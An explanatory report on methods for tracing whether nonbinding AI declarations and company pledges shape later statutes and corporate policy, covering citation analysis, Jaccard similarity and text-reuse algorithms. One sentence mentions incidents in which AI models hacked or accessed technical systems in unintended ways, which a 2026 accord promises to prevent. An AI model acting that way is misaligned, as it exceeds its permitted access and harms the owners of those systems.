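# Do Nonbinding AI Declarations Shape Later Law and Company Policy? Methods and Evidence

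## What it means for a declaration to influence a law or a company

A nonbinding declaration is a public statement of principles or promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Since 2017, governments, international organisations, companies and groups of researchers have issued many of these texts about artificial intelligence. Some list general values, such as fairness and human control. Others contain fairly specific promises, such as letting outside experts attack a model before its release. Promises made by companies are usually called pledges, and a government or company that formally endorses a declaration or pledge is called a signatory. Because these texts are not binding, their importance depends largely on whether legislatures later write similar rules into statutes and whether companies change their own policies.

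### Soft law, binding law and codification

Lawyers use the term soft law for norms that appear in formal texts without legal force, such as declarations, recommendations, guidelines and voluntary codes. Binding law, or hard law, consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which create legal duties. A company that breaks the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, can face a fine, while a company that breaks a pledge usually faces only criticism. The definition above includes the words "as such" because a regulator may treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but the duty it then enforces comes from consumer-protection law and not from the pledge.

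Most international rules on AI are soft law, meaning they are nonbinding. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, add the category "ultra-soft law" for the technical standards that industry bodies write for themselves. They argue that these standards can serve as model rules and so shape what regulators do later. Codification turns a nonbinding norm into a duty in a statute, regulation or treaty.

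Politicians and journalists do not always use the word "binding" in this legal sense. President Trump called the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding too in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but notes that no one knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The accord remains soft law until a court or regulator can act on a missed deadline.

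The following AI texts matter most for the question of influence.

| Date | Text | Who issued or endorsed it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, after a conference of researchers | 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | An expert group that the European Commission appointed | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI |
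| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | Governments, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Principles for AI, and a definition of an AI system that later legislators adapted |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies, then 15, then Apple in July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and transparency |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | A shared view of the risks of the most capable AI |
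| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, others later | A promise to publish a safety framework |
| September 2026 | White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the Accord on Super Intelligence | Six US companies and President Trump | Four layers of internal and external control |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | AI companies and others, through the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation | Ten principles for human-centred AI |

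The date a company signed a declaration matters as much as the date the declaration was published. A company that joined the Seoul commitments late cannot have been acting as a signatory before it joined, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the list of companies was still growing in February 2025.

### Four kinds of trace

Researchers have to infer a declaration's influence from evidence because they cannot observe it directly. The four kinds of evidence are citations of the declaration, reused wording, matching duties, and changed conduct.

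An invented example shows that any one of them can occur alone. Suppose that twenty governments sign a "Lakeside Declaration", in which they write that AI developers should "promptly and candidly disclose serious failures". Over the next few years four things happen:

- One parliament passes an AI law whose preamble welcomes the Lakeside Declaration. The law pays for research centres and contains nothing about failures. This is a citation without reused wording, duty or conduct.
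- A ministry elsewhere publishes a strategy with the goal that firms "promptly and candidly disclose serious failures". It does not name the declaration, and no firm has to do anything. Only the wording has travelled.
- Another legislature requires developers to notify a regulator within 72 hours when a system injures someone. The drafters use their own words and cite nobody, so the only trace is a matching duty. (Firms may or may not obey.)
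- A company in a country with no AI law starts writing to its customers whenever one of its models fails badly. Its conduct has changed, and no document mentions why.

A researcher who searched only for citations would count the research-centre law as a success for the declaration and overlook the 72-hour rule, which is the one that would matter to an injured person. This problem also arises in the EU, where drafters tend to place citations in recitals, the numbered introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no duty by themselves.

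Real cases show the same unevenness. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration the day the company commitments appeared. In it, the leaders wrote that they were "building on the work laid out" at Bletchley (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). This is an explicit citation, but from one declaration to another, not from a law.

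The company commitments from Seoul show the opposite pattern. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One paragraph lists eight "current best practices" that the signatories promise to follow. These are the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and often in the same words. Both texts include the phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). The changes are small. "Incent" became "incentivize", "society's greatest challenges" became "the world's greatest challenges", and an explicit mention of watermarking was removed. AGORA's copy does not name the White House, although the archive warns that its copies may omit footnotes.

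Companies can also fail to do what they promised. At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Nearly six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This is one press report about one point in time, and the companies may have complied later, so researchers have since tried to score compliance more systematically.

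### The counterfactual

A trace of a declaration in a later law or company policy is evidence of influence, but it does not prove that the declaration changed the outcome. Influence is the difference between the actual law or policy and the one that would have existed without the declaration. Researchers cannot observe the second, so they have to estimate it from drafts, interviews, or similar countries and companies that signed no declaration.

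A declaration might add a duty that legislators would otherwise have left out, or it might only supply the wording for a duty they had already decided on. It might also change when a law passes. If a declaration brings a reporting rule forward by three years, a researcher who compares countries after ten years will see no effect. Some critics argue that declarations instead delay law by making it seem unnecessary.

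An estimate of influence also depends on which texts we assume never existed. Suppose a later statute requires developers to protect unreleased model weights. Without the Seoul commitments, the same promise would still have existed in the White House text of 2023, where legislators could have found it. So the Seoul commitments alone might have made no difference to the statute, while the pledges of 2023 and 2024 together might have made a large one. It is often unclear which texts a claim about "the influence of voluntary commitments" covers.

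### Three rival explanations of a match

A law or company policy can come to match an earlier declaration in three main ways without the declaration causing the match.

A declaration and a law may match because both drew on a common source, meaning an earlier text or practice. For example, the model-weights promise appears in both the Seoul text and the earlier White House commitments, so a later statute that matches one matches the other equally well. The White House commitments in turn cite the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, as an example of shared standards for companies to adopt. A statute that reproduced a phrase found only in the Seoul version would be better evidence of Seoul's influence than one that reproduced phrases common to both.

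A shared event, like a shared text, can make a declaration look more influential than it was. In the 2026 accord the companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this promise to a run of incidents that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed. If those companies now tighten their test environments, the accord may be the reason, but the incidents also gave them a strong reason to do so.

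Anticipation, in which drafters write a declaration to fit a law they know is coming, is harder to detect because the declaration still comes first, as it would if it had influenced the law. The White House commitments of July 2023 came before President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which gave binding instructions to federal agencies. A year later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the order as having "built on" the commitments. But the original announcement, which AGORA holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, shows that the administration was already developing an executive order when the companies signed. The White House also called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially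 the same issues.

The officials who wrote the order may have taken some of its content from the companies' commitments. Or the order might have looked much the same without them, if the commitments were an early part of a plan officials already had. The phrase "built on" fits both explanations, and it comes from an administration with an interest in presenting its own commitments as important. The publication dates can't show which explanation is right, but dated drafts of the order from before and after July 2023 could.

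The accord of September 2026 differs in this respect. Its signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference, and Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. If Congress later passes a law requiring outside audits and board committees, it will be hard to argue that the White House was already preparing that law. The accord and the law could still have a common source, since states had already passed laws on the most capable models.

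The remaining rival explanation is reverse influence, in which the company shapes the declaration. Companies often help write the texts they sign, and they have little reason to promise things they find hard to do. When this happens, a match between the declaration and company policy reflects what the companies were already doing. The Seoul commitments asked each signatory to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published such a document before the summit opened, so for them the Seoul text may describe existing practice. A framework published the following winter by a signatory that had none in May 2024 is much better evidence that the pledge had an effect.

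The Dumfries House Principles show how difficult it can be to tell whether a declaration influenced a company or the company influenced the declaration. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, took part in developing them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the text evolved through confidential discussions after a meeting that the King convened in September. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", which suggests that the companies did not simply dictate the result. But without the drafts, an outsider cannot tell which companies compromised or on which points. If one of them announces next year that people will keep control of its systems, the announcement will match the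 principles, but it may also match what that company argued for during the discussions.

### Why agreement among declarations is weak evidence

Many of the texts resemble one another, but resemblance alone does not show that declarations work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich, is the best-known study of this resemblance. It covers 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the Future of Life Institute's principles and the EU ethics guidelines. Of these, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

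The researchers coded each document by hand and found eleven principles. Five appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The least common were dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

These figures show how much the guidelines agree. The study did not measure whether any legislature or company acted on the guidelines, so it cannot show influence on law. The agreement has the same possible explanations as any other match, including shared older sources. "Non-maleficence" and "beneficence" were standard terms in medical ethics decades before anyone wrote principles for AI, and privacy law is older than all of the documents.

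Widespread agreement makes it harder to show that one particular declaration had an effect. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more likely the match is if the declaration had influence than if it had none. Suppose legislators who followed a certain declaration would include a privacy clause 95% of the time, and legislators who had never read it would do so 90% of the time. Finding the clause would then multiply the odds of influence by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the corresponding figures for a solidarity clause were 30% and 3%, finding one would multiply the odds by ten. Researchers therefore learn much more from tracing rare content than from tracing principles that appear in most declarations.

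It is also unclear how much the documents agreed in the first place. Jobin and colleagues grouped many different words under each heading; "justice and fairness" includes equality, diversity, redress and access to technology. Under transparency, the documents differed widely on whether developers should disclose source code, data use, the limitations of a system or investments in AI. Data-protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A law that requires audits and a law that requires explanation software would both match the principle of transparency but impose quite different duties.

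Qiu and Cheng reached a similar result with newer texts and a different method. They used software to find words that were unusually frequent in 47 AI governance documents issued up to 2024, compared with ordinary American English, and then read the passages containing those words. The documents converged on safety, human-centredness and fairness. They argue that part of this agreement comes from drafters' habit of turning verbs into abstract nouns. When "the developer must test the model" becomes "the promotion of safety", signatories can agree without settling who has to do what. They conclude that this ambiguity makes the norms harder to enforce. Their collection is mostly soft law and excludes the EU AI Act because of its length, so it also provides little evidence about which principles were carried into statutes.

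## Following citations from one policy document to another

Drafters sometimes name the earlier texts they relied on, and these citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find. In citation analysis, researchers choose a set of documents, list the sources each one names, and see which sources recur. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the advice that US state education departments have issued on AI in primary and secondary schools. Each state wrote its own nonbinding guidance, so the study shows how such texts spread from one government to another. The same method would work for statutes.

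### Collecting the documents and extracting their sources

Researchers who collect only documents that mention a declaration can't learn how often drafters ignore it. Memon and colleagues looked for every state education department that had issued AI guidance by August 31, 2026, and checked each document against the department's own website. They found guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, totaling 1,539 pages. They used only the latest version of each document, so sources that a state cited in an earlier version and later dropped do not appear.

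They then ran three searches over the text. The first collected hyperlinks and printed web addresses (3,993 matches), the second the names and abbreviations of organisations, frameworks and laws (2,556), and the third the names of other states (189). Of the final results, 35.5% turned up only through a link and 28.8% only through a name. Laws have no website of their own, so a search for links alone would have missed the most cited source, the federal student-privacy law FERPA.

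To identify the source behind each match, the researchers built a dictionary of 122 entries that lists each known source with its websites and the names drafters use for it. The entry for TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes model guidance for schools, includes its name and the title of its toolkit. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the dictionary, and one author checked every entry.

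Much of the work is avoiding false matches. A mention of Google usually refers to a product, so the researchers counted a company only when a word such as "report" or "framework" appeared within 70 characters of its name. They also had to avoid counting West Virginia as Virginia and the Washington Post as the state of Washington. Tracing AI declarations would require similar care, since the White House accord of September 2026 alone has two names.

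The searches returned 6,738 matches. The researchers removed 1,387, mostly links to a state's own website, leaving 5,351 references. They then counted each source only once per state, because the documents range from 2 to 408 pages and a long one may mention the same law dozens of times. This gave 328 distinct sources, with a median of 19 per state.

### Passing references and explicit adoptions

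A simple count gives a footnote the same weight as a copied policy, so one author read every passage in which a state cited another state and sorted the citations into explicit adoptions and references. In an explicit adoption, the drafters take something specific from the other state, such as a passage of text, a policy template or a recommendation, and acknowledge doing so. Wisconsin, for instance, presents some material as "borrowed from" Washington. In a reference, the drafters only point the reader to the other state's work.

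Of the 61 citations between states, only 8 were explicit adoptions. Another 36 were in footnotes or reference lists, and 17 were in lists of resources. Among the adoptions, North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's model of how students should use AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's roadmap for introducing it. The numbers are small enough for one reader's judgment to matter. On a second reading, the author moved Wisconsin's and Wyoming's citations from reference to adoption, which raised the number of adoptions from six to eight.

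Most citations go from later publishers to a few early ones. Oregon published its guidance in August 2023, and North Carolina and Washington followed in January 2024. All three are among the most cited states. Memon discloses having co-written Washington's guidance. Early texts have had more time to be cited, and the researchers did not adjust for that. California also published early, in September 2023, but only four states cite it. Fifteen of the 36 jurisdictions cite no other state.

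### Measuring concentration and overlap

The next step is to ask whether the documents draw on the same few sources. In the schools study, five sources appear in at least half of the documents:

| Source | What it is | States citing it (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Federal student-privacy law | 29 |
| TeachAI | Nonprofit initiative with model guidance | 28 |
| US Department of Education | Federal agency | 28 |
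| COPPA | Federal law on children's online privacy | 27 |
| ISTE | Association for education technology | 20 |

Beyond these, the states cited few sources in common. Of all the sources, 219 (two-thirds) are cited by only one state each. No framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight documents, so none reached even a quarter of the states.

To compare two documents directly, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that both documents cite divided by the number that either one cites. If A and B are the two sets of sources, then

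J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score runs from 0, when two documents have no source in common, to 1, when their sources are identical. Suppose one state cites FERPA, COPPA, TeachAI and a think-tank report, and another cites FERPA, TeachAI, ISTE, UNESCO, a university and a newspaper. They share two of the eight different sources they cite (4 + 6 − 2), so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. If the second state added ten sources that the first does not cite, the similarity would fall to 2/18, or about 0.11. A state with a very long list therefore does not look similar to every other state just because it cites almost everything. The drawback is that a short list and a long one can never score high. Even if the second state's 16 sources included all four of the first state's, the similarity would be only 4/16, or 0.25.

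Across all 630 pairs of jurisdictions, the mean similarity was 0.13, which corresponds to about four shared sources for two states that each cite 19. The table above suggests that these shared sources come mostly from federal law and a few national organisations, since two states picked at random would share, on average, between two and three of the five most cited sources.

Memon and colleagues also tested whether neighbours copy one another. They compared pairs from the same region of the country with pairs from different regions, then shuffled the region labels 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Pairs from the same region were no more similar than pairs from different regions (p = 0.75).

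A Jaccard value is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect if nobody borrowed. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, used the same measure on public registers of the AI systems that governments use. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each register contains, and found a mean similarity of 0.53, four times the figure for the schools guidance. Some of this overlap would probably exist without copying. Every register includes the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and a useful register could hardly omit them. Registers that governments adopted within two years of each other were only slightly more alike than other pairs (0.540 against 0.504), a difference that chance could easily explain. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing.

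### What the citation count missed

Memon and colleagues also compared the wording of the documents and found borrowing that citations would not have shown. They counted identical runs of words and used a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. The comparison turned up 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 almost identical sentences. Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template.

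The number of phrases overstates the extent of copying because the phrases overlap. A copied paragraph of 100 words contains 91 ten-word phrases, so about 69 such paragraphs would produce the total. The matches also don't show who copied whom. Two states may share a sentence because one copied the other or because both copied TeachAI.

Still, the text comparison shows that the 28 citations of TeachAI range from listing it as a resource to reproducing its entire template. The organisation's influence on wording was probably concentrated in a few states, while its visibility was nearly national. It had this influence mostly without helping to prepare the guidance. Of the 22 states that credit contributors, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only 7 name one among the people and organisations that prepared the guidance.

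The study compares guidance only with other guidance, so it does not show whether any of this material later reached a statute. Eight states discuss AI companion apps in their guidance, and five of them had not yet passed a law on the subject. If they do, researchers can compare each new law with the state's earlier nonbinding guidance.

### Databases of policy citations

Researchers can read 36 documents closely, but finding every government that cites a declaration requires a database. The largest is Overton, which a London company launched in 2019. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) describe how its software visits the websites of governments, international organisations, think tanks and charities, downloads their documents, and extracts the references. Adie is from the company. The collection includes white papers, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents. By the company's count,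 the database now holds more than 22 million documents and about 10 million citations from one policy document to another. A researcher can look up a declaration and see which documents cite it, if Overton has indexed the declaration itself.

However, a search that finds no citations is hard to interpret. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025 and found that 10.6% contained a detected reference to another policy document. The share was 38.0% among think-tank documents and 7.4% among government documents. Governments may cite less, or they may cite in ways that the software does not recognise. Overton's matching works best on Western-style references and is more likely to miss those in Chinese or Japanese. It also favours precision over recall, missing some real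 references in order to record fewer false ones, so its counts are best read as minimums.

The coverage is also uneven. The United States accounts for 40.0% of the documents and English for 67.1%, while Asia, Africa and Latin America have relatively few. A declaration's influence on policy would therefore be much easier to detect in the United States than in Kenya.

Citation counts from different dates are hard to compare because Overton finds a policy citation by matching it with a document it already holds, so a larger collection produces more matches. The 2022 study used 4.5 million documents, about a quarter of the number available three years later. If a declaration from 2019 seems to gain citations between two such dates, part of the rise may come from the growth of the database. Murat and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about one policy's influence on another before around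 2009, when Overton's good coverage begins, but all the AI declarations came later.

*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) analysed 1.2 million government documents in Overton, published between 2000 and 2024. In documents from African governments, only 13.2% of policy references were to domestic sources, compared with 73% in the group made up mostly of Western European countries. Other governments never cited 30 of the countries.

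This pattern suggests that governments with fewer domestic sources may be more open to outside texts, including international declarations. But the researchers included only documents with at least one reference, so their data cannot show how often governments cite nothing. They also point out that a foreign document is more likely to enter the database if documents already in it cite it, which favours prominent texts. They do not claim to measure the sources' impact on policy.

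### When a statute names a voluntary text

The strongest citation is one in a binding law that attaches a legal consequence to following a voluntary text. Memon and colleagues give an example from outside AI, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which began as voluntary advice on making websites usable for people with disabilities. In 2024 the US Department of Justice made them a legal requirement for state and local governments under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

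The closest parallel in AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Two states wrote it into law in different ways, with different results.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to protect consumers from AI systems that help make important decisions about them, for example in hiring or lending. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies that used such systems had to take "reasonable care", and they could demonstrate it by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's voluntary framework. The legal news site LawFuel goes further and lists risk management programmes aligned with the NIST framework or with ISO 42001, an international standard, among the act's mandatory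 requirements. Both accounts can be right, since a law can require a programme and also treat it as evidence of care. Either way, a company that ignored the NIST framework would have taken a legal risk.

No company ever faced that risk. As of mid-2025, the act was due to start on February 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025), and the date later moved to June 30. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the act, so the 2024 version will never take effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. It starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel lists the NIST-aligned programmes among the requirements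 that legislators removed, and the new duties for developers and users of these systems do not mention NIST.

A 2025 count of state laws naming NIST's framework would have included Colorado, but a 2027 count will not. A citation in a statute is evidence of what legislators were willing to codify at the time, and they can change their minds before the law affects anyone.

Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Abbott added the reservation that state agencies are to do what is necessary to protect their federal funding if federal law eventually bars states from enforcing AI rules.

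The Texas act prohibits certain uses of AI and gives companies several defences, one of which refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement that applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. Law firms disagree about how this defence works. DLA Piper presents substantial compliance with the profile as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition, so that a company escapes liability for a violation it discovers itself, through feedback, testing, state guidelines or a risk review, provided that it substantially complies with a recognised framework. The clause that DLA Piper quotes ends with the words "an internal review process", which suggests a narrower reading, in which compliance matters when the company's own internal review uncovers the violation.

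Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, the defence changes when NIST revises the profile, without a vote by Texas legislators. A voluntary text can therefore keep shaping a law after the law has passed.

These clauses are strong evidence that the legislators knew the NIST texts and relied on them for content, but weaker evidence that the laws would have been different without them. Colorado's act also accepted the ISO standard, and the Texas act accepts any other nationally or internationally recognised framework. If NIST had never published anything, both legislatures could have offered a similar defence and named another text. The clauses also do not show that NIST's work influenced the decision to regulate AI.

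### Where the method fails

Citation analysis can miss influence when drafters copy without credit, as they did in passages of the schools guidance. The White House promises that reappear in the Seoul commitments may be another case.

The opposite error is to count a ceremonial citation, which adds authority or shows goodwill but changes nothing, as codification. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger note that policymakers sometimes cite evidence because institutional norms expect it, whether or not it is relevant to the decision. A simple test is whether deleting the citation would change what the law does. Deleting the reference to NIST from the Texas clause would change the terms on which it protects a company, but deleting recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which mentions the 2019 ethics guidelines, would leave every duty in the act the same. The recital is therefore not codification, though it may still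 be a clue to what the drafters had read.

Legislators rarely explain in a statute where their ideas came from, which is the most serious problem with using citations to trace a declaration's influence on law. They cite other laws to define terms or prevent conflicts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the replacement for the 2024 act, is typical. Its definitions and main duties refer to FERPA, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Bank Secrecy Act, in each case to settle which rules apply.

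The same bill gives people a right to request "meaningful human review" when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them. Human control over automated decisions is a common theme in AI declarations, but the bill cites none of them as a source for this right. A citation search would therefore find nothing, whether legislators took the idea from a declaration, European privacy law or constituents' complaints. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to look at the bill's earlier drafts, the committee hearings and the wording of the right.

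## Detecting reused wording

Drafters who borrow from a declaration without naming it may still use its wording in the law. Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents, and software can search for it in collections too large to read in full. The methods differ mainly in how much change in wording they allow. The strictest detect only identical runs of words, while the loosest compare meanings and can match sentences with no words in common. Looser methods miss less copying but produce more coincidental matches.

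To illustrate the differences, suppose a declaration states that developers "should promptly disclose serious failures" and a later bill states that they "must promptly disclose all serious failures".

### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest test for reuse is to list the n-grams in each text and count those that appear in both. The declaration's phrase contains four two-word sequences and the bill's contains five. Two appear in both: "promptly disclose" and "serious failures". The phrases share no three-word sequence because the bill's drafters changed the first word and inserted "all" in the middle. Longer sequences are less likely to match by chance, but a single edit to a copied passage can prevent a match. Ten words is a common length, and Memon and colleagues used it for the schools guidance.

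Computers can search for n-grams quickly by converting each one into a short code (a hash) and looking for codes that occur more than once. *STEREO* (2021), a search for reused text in 4.2 million scientific publications, extends each match, or "seed", in both directions and joins copied sentences even when a new sentence separates them. This step took 3.5 months on a computing cluster, so researchers usually discard unpromising pairs of documents before running anything slower.

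### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. If we allow insertions, deletions and substitutions, the invented phrases are two edits apart: replace "should" with "must" and insert "all". To compare pairs of different lengths, researchers convert the distance into a ratio. A common version allows only insertions and deletions, so that a substitution counts as two edits:

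ratio = 1 − D / (length of A + length of B)

Here D is 3 and the phrases have 5 and 6 words, so the ratio is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. (Software usually counts characters instead of words, but the calculation is the same.)

The ratio understates reuse when one text is much longer than the other. If a 200-word section of a law contains a complete 20-word sentence from a declaration, D is 180 and the ratio is 0.18. The partial ratio instead compares the shorter text with the most similar stretch of the longer one, which gives 1 in this example. For the invented phrases, the most similar stretch is the last five words of the bill's version, and the score rises from 0.73 to 0.80.

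In *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, Hermansson and Cross (2016) developed edit-distance software for following a text through successive drafts. It also detects when drafters move a paragraph from one article to another, instead of counting the move as a deletion and an unrelated insertion. They repeated two earlier studies of legislation and found that the software could measure amendments better and much faster than people coding them by hand. Their method best suits versions of a single text, where researchers already know that one draft came from another.

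### Smith-Waterman local alignment

The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Smith and Waterman published in 1981 for genetic sequences, finds the best-matching passages in two texts wherever they occur and ignores the rest. Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, gives a version that works on words. The algorithm fills in a table with one text down the side and the other along the top. Each cell H(i, j) holds the score of the best alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second:

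H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − W, H(i, j−1) − W }

The term s(aᵢ, bⱼ) is a reward if the two words match and a penalty if they do not. W is the penalty for skipping a word in either text. The zero makes the alignment local, because the algorithm abandons an alignment and starts a new one when the score would fall below zero.

The table below uses 2 points for a match, −1 for a mismatch and −1 for a skipped word. These are also the weights in the *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool from the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellowship that compares US state bills with one another and with lobbyists' model legislation. The table omits the extra row and column of zeros that supply the starting values.

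| | must | promptly | disclose | all | serious | failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| should | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| promptly | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| disclose | 0 | 1 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| serious | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| failures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **7** |

For example, the cell where "disclose" meets "disclose" adds 2 for the match to the 2 diagonally above it, giving 4. Skipping "all" subtracts 1, leaving 3, and matching "serious" raises the score to 5. The highest score in the table is 7, from four matching words minus one skipped word. To recover the passage, the algorithm traces the scores back from the cell with the highest score until it reaches a zero, which gives "promptly disclose [all] serious failures".

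The alignment leaves out "should" and "must", which distinguish a recommendation from a duty. A researcher therefore has to read the text around a match to tell whether the drafters codified the norm or only repeated it. Furnas makes a similar point about legislation, where changing "shall" to "may" can transform a provision, and suggests that exact matching may suit laws better than looser methods.

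Looser matching can be useful in other political texts. Furnas invents three speeches in which a colleague is a resident of "the state of Michigan", "the state of Ohio" or "the state of denial". The standard algorithm penalises the change from Michigan to Ohio as heavily as the change to denial, but Furnas's version reduces the penalty when two words have similar meanings. On tweets by members of Congress and their challengers, it gave higher scores to messages that politicians had adapted to a new occasion, such as condolences after two different attacks.

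### Sentence embeddings

To compare whole sentences by meaning, researchers use a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The model learns to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the vector lengths of the two lists. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

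An embedding can match "promptly disclose serious failures" with "notify the regulator of major malfunctions without delay", which no word-based method would connect. But two sentences about the same subject also score high when neither writer has seen the other's text. Cosine similarity between embeddings is therefore better evidence of what a document is about than of where its wording came from. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of several measures of how strongly AI bills emphasise themes such as civil rights or national security.

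### Tracing provisions through Congress

Much of the research on reused legislative text builds on *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014), which used local alignment to find where the provisions of US laws come from. Most bills in Congress fail, but their contents often pass later as part of another bill, and official records of "related bills" miss many of these connections.

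Researchers collected every published version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–2010 and divided them into 119,704 unique sections, which gives 7.2 billion possible pairs. Aligning all of these would have taken too long, so they kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five ten-word sequences, ignoring the most common sequences. This left about 1.6 million pairs, which a cluster of computers aligned in 28 minutes.

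The method compares characters instead of words, adding 2 points for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. It also subtracts 5 points for each gap, plus half a point for every character in the gap. An inserted phrase of 20 characters therefore lowers the score by 15 points, while 20 separate one-character insertions lower it by 110. As a result, the method penalizes an added clause much less than edits scattered through a sentence.

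One example is a Senate bill from June 2009 that would have required employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. The bill never left committee, but the health-care law known as Obamacare, passed the following year, includes nearly the same provision. The matching passages make up 59% of the section in the bill and 55% of the section in the law, so comparing the whole sections would have made them look fairly different. The bill required employers only to "make reasonable efforts" to provide the place. The law left out those words, which made the duty stricter, but the alignment shows this change only as a small gap.

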